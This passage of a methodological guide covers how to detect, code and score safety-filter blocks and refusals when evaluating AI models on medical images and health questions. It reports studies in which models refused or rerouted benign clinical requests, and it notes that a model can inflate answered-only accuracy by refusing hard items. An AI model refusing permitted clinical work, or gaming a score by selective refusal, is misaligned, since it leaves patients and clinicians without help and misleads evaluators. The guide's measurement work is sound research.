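| HTTP status and error code | Separates a blocked prompt from a server fault |
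| Stop reason and refusal category | Shows whether a safety measure ended the reply |
| Filter ratings, if the vendor returns them | Shows what the filter reacted to |
| Token counts | Shows whether a blocked answer had begun |
| Full raw text | Allows someone else to check the coding |
| Request identifier | Helps the vendor trace a disputed block |

Vendors use different names for these fields. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* has a "blockReason" for a blocked prompt and a "finishReason" for why an answer ended. "SAFETY" means the model stopped because the content might violate safety policies, and "MAX_TOKENS" means the answer reached the length limit set by the developer. Either can cut an answer off mid-sentence, so a researcher who saved only the text couldn't tell a safety block from a length limit that was too low. Google also returns the model version, the time of the request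 and a response identifier.

On Azure, the log should include the filter results even when the reply looks normal, because Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells developers to check those results to see whether the filter ran.

Anthropic's refusal category gives the name of the classifier that blocked the request, but it can also be empty. Anthropic describes an empty category as normal, so it doesn't prove that the model itself refused. The accompanying explanation is meant for people to read, and its wording may change, so a program shouldn't search it for particular phrases.

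The reported model name isn't conclusive either. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign that their refused requests had reached a fallback model, but they treated the name as a best-effort signal, not a confirmed record of what happened inside Anthropic's system.

### Eight possible outcomes

Once the log is complete, each reply needs exactly one code. The examples below are replies to a skin photograph and the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?"

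| Code | Example of what comes back | Is it a block? |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | "Most likely psoriasis, although eczema is possible." | No |
| Blocked on input | An error with the code "content_filter" and no text | Yes |
| Trained refusal | "I can't diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Please see a doctor." | Yes |
| Truncated | "The irregular border and uneven colour suggest", followed by a safety stop reason | Yes |
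| Sent to fallback | "This looks like ringworm," with Opus reported as the model | Yes |
| Abstention | "The photograph is too blurred to tell a mole from a melanoma." | No |
| Technical failure | "Rate limit exceeded" | No |
| Unreadable | "B or D", when the question asks for one letter | No |

The order of the checks matters because a reply can seem to fit two codes. The coder should first set aside technical failures, including answers that reached the length limit before giving a diagnosis. Next, the coder checks the reported model and, if a different model wrote the reply, records "sent to fallback", however good the answer is. The coder then checks the error code and stop reason for a safety block. Only the remaining replies need a judgement about their text.

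A truncated answer may arrive with no text, as it usually does on Azure when the researcher isn't streaming. The coder should still label it "truncated" if the record shows that the model had started writing. Token counts can help establish this, so the log should include them. On Anthropic's API, a refusal before any output has an output count of zero.

The label "unreadable" is for replies in which the model tried to answer but neither a program nor a person can extract a single answer. These replies usually result from a problem with the instructions or the model's ability to follow them, and they don't involve a safety measure.

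The hardest distinction is between a trained refusal and an abstention. Li and colleagues separate refusals that cite a lack of capability from those that cite the model's rules. That helps, but safety training may have taught a model to claim that it lacks a capability. A practical convention is to code a reply as an abstention only if it gives a reason specific to the image, such as poor focus or a missing view, and to code a blanket statement about medical images as a trained refusal. This will misclassify some replies, so the researcher should write the convention down before coding and count the doubtful cases.

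### Hedged answers and keyword matching

Many researchers identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This is quick and gives the same result every time, but medical answers often contain cautious language, so the search can misclassify them. It would count "I cannot examine the patient, but this looks like shingles" as a refusal even though the answer includes a diagnosis, and it would probably miss "A dermatologist would be the best person to assess this", which gives no diagnosis.

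*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in language models, measured how often keyword matching fails to detect refusals. Two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models, and the researchers compared the labels with the results of a 31-phrase list. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals (its precision). It caught 56.4% of all refusals (its recall), missing 41 of 94, mostly ones with indirect wording. Using the list alone would have given a refusal rate of about 29%, when the true rate was 47%.

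Keyword matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies. A classifier trained to recognise refusals agreed on 96.3%. The replies that human annotators disagreed on tended to ask for clarification, or to state a limitation and then offer partial help. A cautious model might reply to a scan in either of these ways.

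A language model can also sort the replies, but it makes mistakes too. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) combined keyword matching with a small language model as judge, and together they labelled 218,901 replies as refusals. A later check, validated against human reviewers, found that 36.5% of these were probably not genuine refusals. The correction mostly affected a couple of models that wrote long, hedged replies. For one of them, the apparent "tax" from safety training fell from 20.5% to 1.9%.

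In a comparison of models, a refusal detector's overall error rate matters less than whether its errors fall more heavily on some models than on others. A detector that mistakes hedging for refusal will overcount refusals most for the model that hedges most, even if the researcher applies the same detector to every model.

Written rules reduce the problem. Li and colleagues judge a reply by whether it carries out the request, ignoring any stated refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and it labels a reply that only asks for clarification as ambiguous. In a medical image test, a diagnosis surrounded by warnings would therefore count as answered, while a reply such as "Could you tell me where the rash is?" would need a separate rule.

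### Checking the codes with two people

Two people should code the same replies independently, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. They don't have to code every reply, because the log is enough to classify most input blocks and fallbacks. Their sample should focus on free-text replies and include some from every model.

Simple percentage agreement can look better than it is. If 95% of replies are ordinary answers, two coders who label everything "answered" will agree all the time without having detected a single refusal. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

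κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The keyword list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed with the human labels on 77.5% of replies. The human labellers marked 47% of the replies as refusals and the list marked 28.5%, so they would agree on about 51.3% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.513) ÷ (1 − 0.513), or 0.54. Kappa between the two human labellers was 0.81.

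Annotators can have a high overall kappa and still disagree often about a rare category. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 95.8% of 500 replies, with a kappa of 0.84. Most of the replies were clear refusals, and the agreement rate on partial refusals was only 48.57%. A medical study should therefore report agreement for each code, especially for trained refusals and abstentions.

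Practice rounds help coders refine their rules. Li and colleagues tried their scheme three times on 20 to 25 replies, discussing disagreements and revising the rules after each round. Two of them then independently coded 100 new replies and agreed on every one about whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all. They used these labels to check a language model judge, which matched 95 of the 100, and then had it label all 3,200 replies. Researchers with a large benchmark could do the same, but they should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements, because afterwards it no longer measures independent agreement.

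### An audit of Claude Fable 5 on health questions

*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, October 2026) shows why it helps to define outcomes in advance and what is lost when one goes unrecorded. The researchers entered 500 questions into Claude Fable 5 between June 9 and 12, just after its launch. The questions came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of 3,173 health questions of the kind people type into search engines. All 500 were text only, so the study provides no direct evidence about images.

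The researchers defined three outcomes before they began coding. They counted a question as a fallback if a notice of the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared before any answer, and they recorded truncated answers separately. They counted a question as a refusal only if no model gave a substantive answer. Two reviewers coded whether each question was a fallback and agreed on 474 of the 500, with a kappa of 0.90. A third reviewer settled the other 26.

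Fable 5 sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to the fallback model. It began answering the other 257, but safety interruptions cut off 21 of those answers, leaving 236 complete answers from Fable 5 itself, or 47.2% coverage. The 48.6% fallback rate is consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, which covered sessions of every kind.

The fallback rate was 88.9% for cancer (32 of 36 questions), 79.3% for reproductive and obstetric questions, 68% for infectious disease and 26.3% for mental and behavioural health (5 of 19). Several of these groups are small, so the study gives good evidence that the rate differs between clinical domains but only weak evidence about their exact order.

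The type of question also seemed to matter. The system sent 63.1% of questions about prognosis or severity to fallback, but only 1 of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. However, the diagnosis and treatment questions rarely named a disease, and 27 of the 30 questions containing the word "cancer" went to fallback. The researchers could not separate the effect of question type from that of vocabulary, so these results do not show that an image benchmark made up of diagnostic questions would avoid the filter.

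The filter could be unpredictable. For example, Fable 5 fully answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but sent the same question about low blood pressure to Opus.

The researchers also gave the 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95 of them (19%).

| | Gemini answered | Gemini declined |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 sent to fallback | 218 | 25 |
| Fable 5 did not send to fallback | 187 | 70 |

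Gemini declined 10.3% of the questions that Fable 5 sent to fallback and 27.2% of the others, so whatever triggered the Fable classifier evidently wasn't what made Gemini decline. These rates don't show which model was more useful, because Gemini's users got no answer when it declined, while Fable 5's users may have received one from Opus. Access route and date also confound the comparison, since the researchers used Gemini through its API on June 14 and Fable 5 through the web interface several days earlier.

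The web interface also limited the sample. The researchers had to enter every question by hand during the four days Fable 5 was available, so they took the first 500 in alphabetical order. The first word of a question in this collection often determines its type, so alphabetical order favoured some types over others. Questions about prognosis or severity made up 32% of the sample but only 13.4% of the full collection. The headline figure changed little when Adiniaev and colleagues reweighted the results to match the full collection. The fallback rate was then 48.8% when weighted by question type and 47.5% when weighted by clinical domain.

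The most serious gap is that the researchers did not record whether Opus answered the 243 questions it received. The study therefore can't show how many users went without an answer, an outcome the researchers had defined in advance. They also entered each question only once and did not independently check that all 500 were harmless; 73 were flagged for sensitive subjects such as emergencies or mental health. The 48.6% is therefore best read as a fallback rate on apparently harmless questions. It would overstate over-refusal if some of those questions fell within the areas Anthropic meant to block.

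### Filters that change under the same model name

Nobody can now repeat that audit on the system it tested, because Anthropic has since changed the safety classifiers while keeping the name "Claude Fable 5". Anthropic suspended the model on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls, and brought it back on July 1. By then it had trained another cybersecurity classifier, which it acknowledged would flag harmless coding requests more often. In August it narrowed the biology classifier.

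A gradual or sudden change in a filter over time is called drift. Because of drift, a test run is evidence about the filter during a particular period, and a different result in a later run doesn't show that the first was wrong.

Drift is hard to confirm from outside unless the vendor announces it. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Lee (2026), a developer at LG Electronics, reported that Azure had begun rating the same prompts "low" for violence after previously blocking them as "high", although Lee had not changed the filter configuration. The moderator's reply dealt with the customer's settings and did not confirm any change to the filter, so the cause is unclear. Dated logs of the filter's ratings would at least let a researcher establish when such a change began.

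To limit the damage from drift, a researcher can run all the models over the same days, alternating between them item by item, so that no model's results come entirely from before or after a change. To detect drift, the researcher can set aside a small group of images and send them at the start, middle and end of the run. If a filter blocks 6 of 30 such images on Monday and 15 on Friday, it has probably changed, and the researcher should report the two periods separately or start again.

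## Measuring how often benign images are blocked, and which ones

Measuring how often a service blocks benign clinical images, and which ones, requires a study designed for that purpose. A benchmark designed to measure accuracy is poorly suited to it because the images were chosen to test diagnosis. It might contain 300 photographs of forearms and two of genitals, and perhaps nobody checked that every image was harmless. A filter that blocked both genital photographs and nothing else would have a block rate of under 1% on this set.

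### Choosing and certifying the images

Two clinicians should judge each item independently before any model receives it, because a clinician who knows that a filter blocked an image may look for a reason to justify the block. They should mark the item benign only if the image is lawful and de-identified, the question is one they would put to a colleague, and the vendor's rules allow the request. If they disagree, the researcher should leave the item out of the main sample or report it separately.

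The clinicians should certify the image and the question as a pair, because DUAL-Bench shows that an item can be harmful even when its question is harmless. In a medical study, the question is more likely than the image to make an item harmful.

The sample also needs enough images from every group, or stratum, that a filter might treat differently. The obvious ways to group clinical images are by body site (face, limbs, breast, genitals and so on), image type (photograph, slide, scan or endoscopy frame) and skin tone. Dermatologists often classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (very dark), and researchers may merge the six types into three pairs. Each skin tone should appear at each body site, because if all the genital photographs showed light skin, a researcher couldn't tell whether a filter was reacting to the body site or the skin tone.

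Nobody should upload photographs of undressed children, even from a hospital archive, without legal advice and the vendor's written agreement.

The overall block rate depends on the share of images in each stratum. A filter that blocks 30% of genital photographs and 2% of others would block 16% of a sample split evenly between them, but only 3.4% of the photographs in a clinic where 5% show genitals. The study should report the rate for each stratum and weight any overall rate by each stratum's share of the images in the clinic or archive being studied.

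### Finding what triggered the block

If a service blocks a photograph of a genital ulcer submitted with the question "Which organism causes it?", the trigger could be the picture or the wording. A researcher can test each separately by submitting the picture with a neutral question and the original question with a neutral picture.

| Image | Question | What a block suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Genital ulcer | Which organism causes it? | Something about this item triggers a safety measure |
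| Genital ulcer | What colours does this image show? | The picture is enough |
| Healthy hand | Which organism causes it? | The wording is enough |
| Healthy hand | What colours does this image show? | The service blocks plainly harmless requests, or the set-up is faulty |

If the service blocks only the first pair, the combination may be the trigger. An output filter could also produce this pattern, because a neutral question leads to an answer with nothing to block. The stop reason and token count in the log can help distinguish these explanations.

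The control picture should be a real photograph, because models may respond to a blank one by asking for a better image. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues replaced 183 medical images with a plain grey rectangle, and all nine commercial models they tested asked for a better image every time. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a language model that received only the text of 696 questions asked for the missing image on 251 of them. Counting those replies as wrong lowered its accuracy from 46.1% to 29.5%. These requests are sensible abstentions, and a coder who labelled them as refusals would greatly overstate the block rate.

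### Repeating the test without inflating the sample

A single run can't show whether a block is consistent. In *Beyond Human 'Eyes' in Neurosurgical Exams*, Sozer, Erol and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini on 108 image questions from Turkish neurosurgery board exams, using the models' APIs in November 2024. They asked each question twice with each of two prompts. GPT-4o occasionally refused a question, then sometimes answered it when the researchers repeated the prompt or tried the other one. Grok and Gemini gave valid answers every time.

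Sozer and colleagues scored GPT-4o's refusals as wrong answers but did not report how many there were. With one of the prompts, GPT-4o got 45 questions right on the first run and 54 on the second. The rise may be due to chance, or fewer refusals in the second run may have contributed to it. Refusal counts for each run would have helped to settle this.

With three runs per item, a researcher can sort the images into those the service always, sometimes or never blocks. An image that it blocks every time probably scores well above a classifier's blocking threshold. One that it blocks once in three runs may score close to the threshold, or the model's own refusals may vary between runs.

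Extra runs don't provide extra images, however. If a service treats each image the same way every time, 300 requests about 100 images contain no more information about the block rate than 100 requests do. For *n* images with *k* runs each, the effective sample size is roughly

*nk* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of different runs of the same image. With 100 images, three runs and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 requests are worth about 115 independent ones. The same problem arises when a benchmark asks several questions about one image, or includes several photographs of one patient.

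### An interval for a small sample

Suppose a service blocks 6 of 40 genital photographs on the first run, a rate of 15%. Another 40 photographs would probably give a somewhat different rate, so the researcher should report an interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples and low rates:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In this formula, *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of images and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 40:

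- *p* + *z*²/2*n* = 0.15 + 0.0480 = 0.1980
- *z* times the square root = 1.96 × 0.0615 = 0.1206
- 1 + *z*²/*n* = 1.0960

The lower limit is (0.1980 − 0.1206) ÷ 1.0960, or 7.1%, and the upper limit is (0.1980 + 0.1206) ÷ 1.0960, or 29.1%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 14 to more than 1 in 4.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when there are no blocks. For 0 blocks in 40 photographs, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any blocking, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 8.8%. To estimate a block rate near 15% to within about five percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 200 images in that stratum.

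### Published rates by image type

Few published tests follow this design, but some count the images a model left unanswered. *Large language models for dermatological image interpretation* (Cirkel, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on skin photographs. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested three on panoramic dental X-rays, which show the whole mouth. The counts from both papers appear below, with those from Gurram and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues' older test of GPT-4V on pathology images.

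| Study | Images | Model and access route | Test date | Items without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirkel and colleagues | Skin photographs | Llama 3.2 90B, run locally | December 2024 | 91 of 500 (18.2%) |
| Cirkel and colleagues | Skin photographs | Five commercial models, API | December 2024 | 0 of 500 for each |
| Lu and colleagues | Pathology images | GPT-4V, hosted by OpenAI | February 2024 | 24 of 52 (46%) after up to three attempts |
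| Gurram and colleagues | Scans and colonoscopy | Nine commercial models, API | October 2026 | At most 0.4% of 1,115 for each |
| Saravi and colleagues | Dental X-rays | GPT-5.4, API | March 2026 | 227 of 8,460 (2.7%) |
| Saravi and colleagues | Dental X-rays | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, API | March 2026 | 0 of 8,460 for each |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the studies defined a non-answer differently and some retried when they got one. Several of the non-answers are probably not safety blocks.

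### Skin and genital photographs

In the dermatology study, the commercial models diagnosed every photograph, even with their vendors' filters. The only model that refused was one the researchers ran on their own machine, so its refusals came from its training, not a vendor's filter. A smaller model from the same family, Llama 3.2 11B, refused nothing.

Cirkel and colleagues used 500 photographs from two public atlases and covered four diseases. The refusals were very unevenly distributed:

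| Disease | Photographs | Refused by Llama 3.2 90B | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erysipelas (a bacterial skin infection) | 85 | 20 | 23.5% | 15.8% to 33.6% |
| Psoriasis | 254 | 50 | 19.7% | 15.3% to 25.0% |
| Vitiligo | 108 | 21 | 19.4% | 13.1% to 27.9% |
| Rosacea | 53 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.8% |

The researchers report that the model refused mainly photographs of intimate areas. That would explain the rosacea result, because rosacea mostly affects the face. So the disease itself probably wasn't the trigger, and psoriasis photographs showing only elbows and knees might have produced few refusals or none.

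The study doesn't give a separate count for intimate photographs, so evaluators can't use it to estimate how many genital images a benchmark is likely to lose. It also doesn't break down the refusals by skin tone. The photographs came from public teaching atlases, which are a fairly safe source of harmless material, but nobody reviewed them individually before the test.

For the five commercial models, 0 refusals in 500 gives an interval of 0% to about 0.8% for the refusal rate. This is good evidence that their APIs accepted ordinary dermatology photographs in December 2024, including some of intimate areas, but it is weak evidence about today's models and filters.

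Other dermatology papers do not report how often models refused images. *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cirone, 2024) compared GPT-4V with the open model LLaVA on photographs of moles and melanomas. It reports that GPT-4V was 85% accurate over 60 combinations of image and prompt, but does not give a refusal count. GPT-4V may not have refused any, but readers shouldn't have to guess, especially since it often refused medical images in other tests from that period.

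### Pathology slides

Pathology slides contain no nudity and usually nothing a layperson would find gory, yet they have produced some of the highest refusal rates. GPT-4V left 24 questions unanswered, but only 5 once the researchers added a clinical summary, so the images alone can't have caused the refusals. More recently, Claude Fable 5 refused 41.5% of the pathology image questions in Okonkwo and colleagues' evaluation.

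By contrast, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 varied image questions to five models through APIs, and only 32 of the 23,755 requests with images got no response. Four were GPT-5.5 requests about pathology images that ended without a completion, which could be blocks or technical faults. The provider of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the other 28, which were questions about infographics, so a benchmark can also lose items to rejections unrelated to medicine.

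The type of image therefore predicts the block rate poorly unless one also knows the model, the filter and the wording of the prompt. For example, a biology classifier may flag a slide that a nudity filter would not.

### Scans, endoscopy and dental X-rays

Gurram and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. They used image-editing software to erase lesions from medical images, then tested whether each model still reported them. The main test used 1,115 views from 507 cases, covering colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. The nine models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Six models gave no unreadable answers, and the other three each gave them for at most 0.4% of views, or about five.

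"Unreadable" isn't the same as "blocked", though, and the study has no separate code for refusals. The software repeated a failed request up to six times before scoring it as unreadable. If blocks counted as failed requests, an image could have been blocked twice and answered on the third attempt, and the record would show an ordinary answer. The prompt also required a tagged reply, and the software treated untagged replies as plain answers, so it might have misclassified refusals written in ordinary prose.

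The models could also choose "refer" when an image was usable but they couldn't decide on an answer. The researchers treated this as a judgement about the image, which is what an abstention should be, but a model could also have chosen it just to be cautious.

The paper's main text also gives the unreadable rate for all nine models, but according to the appendix, the researchers recorded the share per model only for an early run of two models on 150 cases. The exact figure of 0.4% is therefore somewhat uncertain. The general conclusion is safer, because every model correctly answered at least 82.9% of the questions about images in which the lesion was intact, which would have been impossible with widespread refusals.

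The low rate may not apply to dermatology or pathology, because the main test contained no skin photographs or pathology slides. The prompt also described the model as a medical imaging assistant "used for research", which may have made refusals less likely than with a question alone.

In the dental study, GPT-5.4's 227 "refusals" look like abstentions. Saravi and colleagues told each model to return a record in a fixed format, with a field called "unable_to_determine", and counted a refusal whenever the model set that field to true. All 25,380 requests in the study returned a valid record, which would not have happened if a filter had stopped the request or the reply. They describe the 227 as content-policy refusals in one place and attribute them to ambiguous images in another.

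The distribution supports the second explanation:

| Main finding on the X-ray | GPT-5.4 "unable to determine" |
|---|---|
| No annotated disease | 14.2% |
| Impacted tooth | 5.9% |
| Lesion at the tip of a root | 4.7% |
| Tooth decay | 1.6% |
| Deep tooth decay | 0.1% |

There is no obvious reason for a safety filter to block X-rays without disease most often. The prompt described a patient with three weeks of pain in the back teeth, so "unable to determine" may well be the right response when the X-ray shows no cause.

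The 14.2% is also less certain than it appears, because it comes from only 27 X-rays with no annotated disease. The researchers sent each X-ray 12 times, varying only the patient's stated race and sex, and about 46 of the resulting 324 requests received no judgement. If the requests were independent, the 95% interval would be 11% to 18%. But the model could have failed on the same four or so X-rays every time, and four of 27 gives an interval of 6% to 32%.

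Block rates are harder to estimate from smaller or less detailed tests. Gemini declined all 16 images in *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?*, a test from May 2025. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, which used 476 neurosurgery questions, more than 13% of Claude Opus's replies could not be parsed by the program. Those replies may include correct answers in the wrong format as well as refusals, so the figure can't be used as a block rate.

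### How missing items bias the score

Even an accurate block rate doesn't reveal how far the blocks have distorted a model's score. That depends on how well the model would have done on the blocked items. Let *c* be coverage, *A* the accuracy on answered items and *B* the accuracy the model would have had on the blocked ones. Its accuracy on the full set would have been *cA* + (1 − *c*)*B*, so

answered-only accuracy − full-set accuracy = (1 − *c*) × (*A* − *B*)

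The bias in the answered-only score is small if blocks are rare or if the blocked items are about as easy as the others. For a model that answers 80% of the items and gets 75% of those right, the score is six points too high if the model would have got 45% of the blocked items right, and three points too low if it would have got 90% right. Nobody observes *B*, the accuracy the model would have had on the blocked items.

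Statisticians classify missing data by what caused the gaps. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to the items, as when a network fault deletes every tenth reply in a shuffled test. *A* and *B* then differ only by chance, and answered-only accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy on the full set.

Data are *missing at random*, a rather misleading name, if the gaps depend only on features that the researcher has recorded. A filter might block genital photographs more often than others but choose among the genital photographs without regard to their difficulty. Data are *missing not at random* if the gaps are related to the answer in a way that the recorded features can't explain. In symbols, let *R* stand for whether the model answered, *X* for the recorded features and *Y* for whether its answer would have been correct. Missing at random means that

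P(*R* | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* | *X*)

so once we know the features, knowing whether the answer would have been correct tells us nothing more about the chance of a block.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 60 photographs of arms and 40 of genitals. A model answers all 60 arm questions and gets 48 right (80%). A filter blocks 20 of the genital photographs, and the model gets 10 of the other 20 right (50%). Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 58 out of 80, or 72.5%.

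If the filter chose among the genital photographs without regard to difficulty, the model would probably have got about half of the blocked ones right. Its full score would then be 68%, making the answered-only score 4.5 points too high. If the filter instead blocked the sharpest close-ups, which are also the easiest to diagnose, the model might have got 16 of those 20 right. Its full score would then be 74%, and the answered-only score would be slightly too low, but the researcher would see the same data as in the first case.

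A safety classifier's blocks can be related to whether the model would diagnose an image correctly, even though the classifier isn't given the diagnosis, because both process the same picture. Good lighting and a close view reveal more of the explicit detail that the classifier reacts to, and they also give the model more to base a diagnosis on. Trained refusals could block harder images instead, if a model declines more readily when it is unsure. In either case, the data would be missing not at random unless the researcher had recorded the features responsible.

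### GPT-4 Vision and the New England Journal's image quiz

Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*, tested nine models on 945 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s weekly image quiz. The journal's readers had voted on the same multiple-choice questions more than 85 million times, so the researchers had an unusually good measure of each question's difficulty, the share of people who had answered it correctly.

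GPT-4 Vision, which the researchers accessed through OpenAI's API, answered 718 cases (76%). It refused others with replies such as "I'm sorry, I cannot provide medical diagnoses or interpret medical images." The three Claude 3 models and all the open models answered every case. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision answered all but one, which was blocked with the reason "OTHER". The researchers counted unanswered cases as not correct.

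GPT-4 Vision tended to answer easier cases. On average, 50.0% of readers correctly answered the cases that the model answered, compared with 47.6% for those it refused (*p* = 0.033). The model was also more likely to answer when the image was smaller or the question was longer (*p* < 0.001 for both).

The difference in difficulty is probably real, but it is small. If it affected GPT-4 Vision as much as it affected the readers, dropping the refused cases would have raised the model's accuracy by 0.24 × 2.4, or about 0.6 percentage points. Question length could matter more. A longer question usually contains more of the patient's history, which might help a model that reads text better than pictures. The readers' votes wouldn't fully reflect that advantage, because a case that is hard for doctors isn't always hard for a model.

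Kaczmarczyk and colleagues could not establish why the model refused. They suggest that the refusals may have been a response to inappropriate images, a way to protect patients' privacy, or a result of training that favored no answer over a wrong one. If either of the first two explanations is right, a researcher could record which images show a face or a naked body and adjust for that. If the third is right, whether an answer is missing would depend on how likely it was to be wrong, and no recorded feature would fully account for that.

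### Testing whether blocking is selective

Most medical benchmarks don't come with millions of human votes, but a researcher comparing several models can use the other models' answers to measure how difficult each item is. The researcher calculates the share of the other models that answered each item correctly, using only models that answered every item, and then compares the average share for the blocked items with the average for the answered ones.

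The difficulty calculation has to exclude the model under test. Cirkel and colleagues, for example, report that all seven of their models correctly diagnosed 58 of the 500 photographs. They scored refusals as errors, so none of the 91 photographs that Llama 3.2 90B refused could be among those 58, however easy they were. A difficulty measure based on all seven models would make the refused photographs look harder than they are.

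Suppose the other models average 82% on 20 blocked items and 66% on 80 answered items, a gap of 16 points. A permutation test checks whether chance could easily produce this gap. A program shuffles the labels "blocked" and "answered" among the 100 items, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 10,000 times. If 120 of the shuffles give a gap of 16 points or more in either direction, the *p*-value is about 0.012, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Where several items use the same image and the filter blocks them together, the program should shuffle the labels by image rather than by item. The blocked items here are easier than the rest, so answered-only accuracy probably understates what the model could do.

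Researchers can compare block rates directly across image types and body sites. Llama 3.2 90B refused none of the 53 rosacea photographs. If it had refused every kind of skin photograph at its overall rate of 18.2%, the chance of this would have been 0.818⁵³, or about 1 in 42,000. This assumes the photographs are independent, which may not be quite true of an atlas, but the result is too extreme for that to matter much.

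Comparisons between patient groups need more care, because the groups may differ in what their photographs show. Suppose a filter blocks only photographs of genitals, which make up 40 of 100 photographs of light skin and 80 of 100 photographs of dark skin. If it blocks 30% of the genital photographs in each group, it blocks 12 photographs of light skin and 24 of dark skin. The overall block rate is twice as high for dark skin only because more of those photographs show genitals. An imbalance in the other direction could hide a real difference in how the filter treats skin tones. Researchers should therefore compare skin tones within each body site, or use a regression that includes both skin tone and body site.

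Five body sites, five image types and three skin-tone groups make 75 possible combinations, and some will have unusual block rates by chance, so it helps to name the two or three most important comparisons before the test. A comparison may also find no clear difference because too few images were blocked. If a service blocks only eight images in total, hardly any pattern could be detected with confidence.

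These checks use what the researcher can observe about a blocked item, so they can reveal selective blocking but can't rule it out. Repeated runs give some direct evidence about the missing answers. If a model is right on 75% of the items it always answers, but only 40% of those it refuses at first and answers later, the blocked items are probably harder for it. The items it refuses every time may differ from both groups. If the vendor offers a less restrictive filter setting, the researcher can test the same model on those items under that setting, as a separate condition.

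## Scoring a model that was blocked on some images

A researcher who knows which images a filter blocked, and whether they were easy or hard, still has to choose a rule for scoring the model. Let *N* be the number of items in the benchmark, *B* the number blocked and *C* the number the model answered correctly. In the example of 100 images, *N* is 100, *B* is 20 and *C* is 60, and the other 20 answers are wrong. Suppose each question has four options, and a fallback model would get 13 of the 20 blocked items right. The model's accuracy is then 60%, 65%, 73% or 75%, depending on the rule.

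| Rule | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop blocked items | *C* ÷ (*N* − *B*) | 75% | When the model answers, how often is it right? |
| Count them as wrong | *C* ÷ *N* | 60% | How often does someone who sends an image get a correct answer from this model? |
| Credit a chance guess | (*C* + *gB*) ÷ *N* | 65% | What would the model probably have scored if it had guessed whenever it was blocked? |
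| Accept the fallback model's answer | (*C* + *F*) ÷ *N* | 73% | How often does the whole service give a correct answer? |
| Report three outcomes | *C* ÷ *N*, *W* ÷ *N*, *B* ÷ *N* | 60% correct, 20% wrong, 20% blocked | What happened to the images? |

Here *g* is the probability of guessing correctly, *F* is the number of blocked items the fallback model gets right, and *W* is the number of wrong answers.

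### How each rule can mislead

Dropping blocked items produces answered-only accuracy, which is the easiest of these scores to game. A model that answered only the five easiest images and got them all right would score 100%. The score can also rise by accident, with no change to the model, if a vendor widens its filter and the newly blocked images are hard ones.

Counting blocks as wrong gives all-items accuracy, which a model can't raise by refusing. But this rule treats no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad. A model that gets 60 items right and leaves 40 unanswered scores 60%, the same as one that gets 60 right and 40 wrong, though most doctors would prefer the first. A model can also raise its score by guessing. If a developer trained the model to pick an option at random rather than refuse, it would get about five of the 20 blocked items right instead of none.

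If a blocked question is credited as a chance guess, refusing and guessing earn the same score on average, so neither is rewarded over the other. Exams with negative marking work similarly. For example, they may deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer to a four-option question, so that a random guess scores zero on average. However, crediting a guess gives the model marks for answers that nobody received. Open questions also have no fixed guessing rate, so the evaluator has to choose one.

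If the fallback model's answers count, the score reflects both models. A weak model with an extremely sensitive filter could get a high score because a stronger fallback model would handle almost every image. Some items may still have no answer, because the fallback model can refuse too. According to UK AISI, Anthropic's API also does not report why the first model declined a request if a fallback model answers it.

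Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and blocks separately avoids most of these problems, because a model that turns wrong answers into refusals shows fewer wrong answers and more blocks. But to rank models on these three numbers, someone has to decide how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than no diagnosis, and the answer may differ between a teaching tool and a cancer clinic.

### The lowest and highest possible scores

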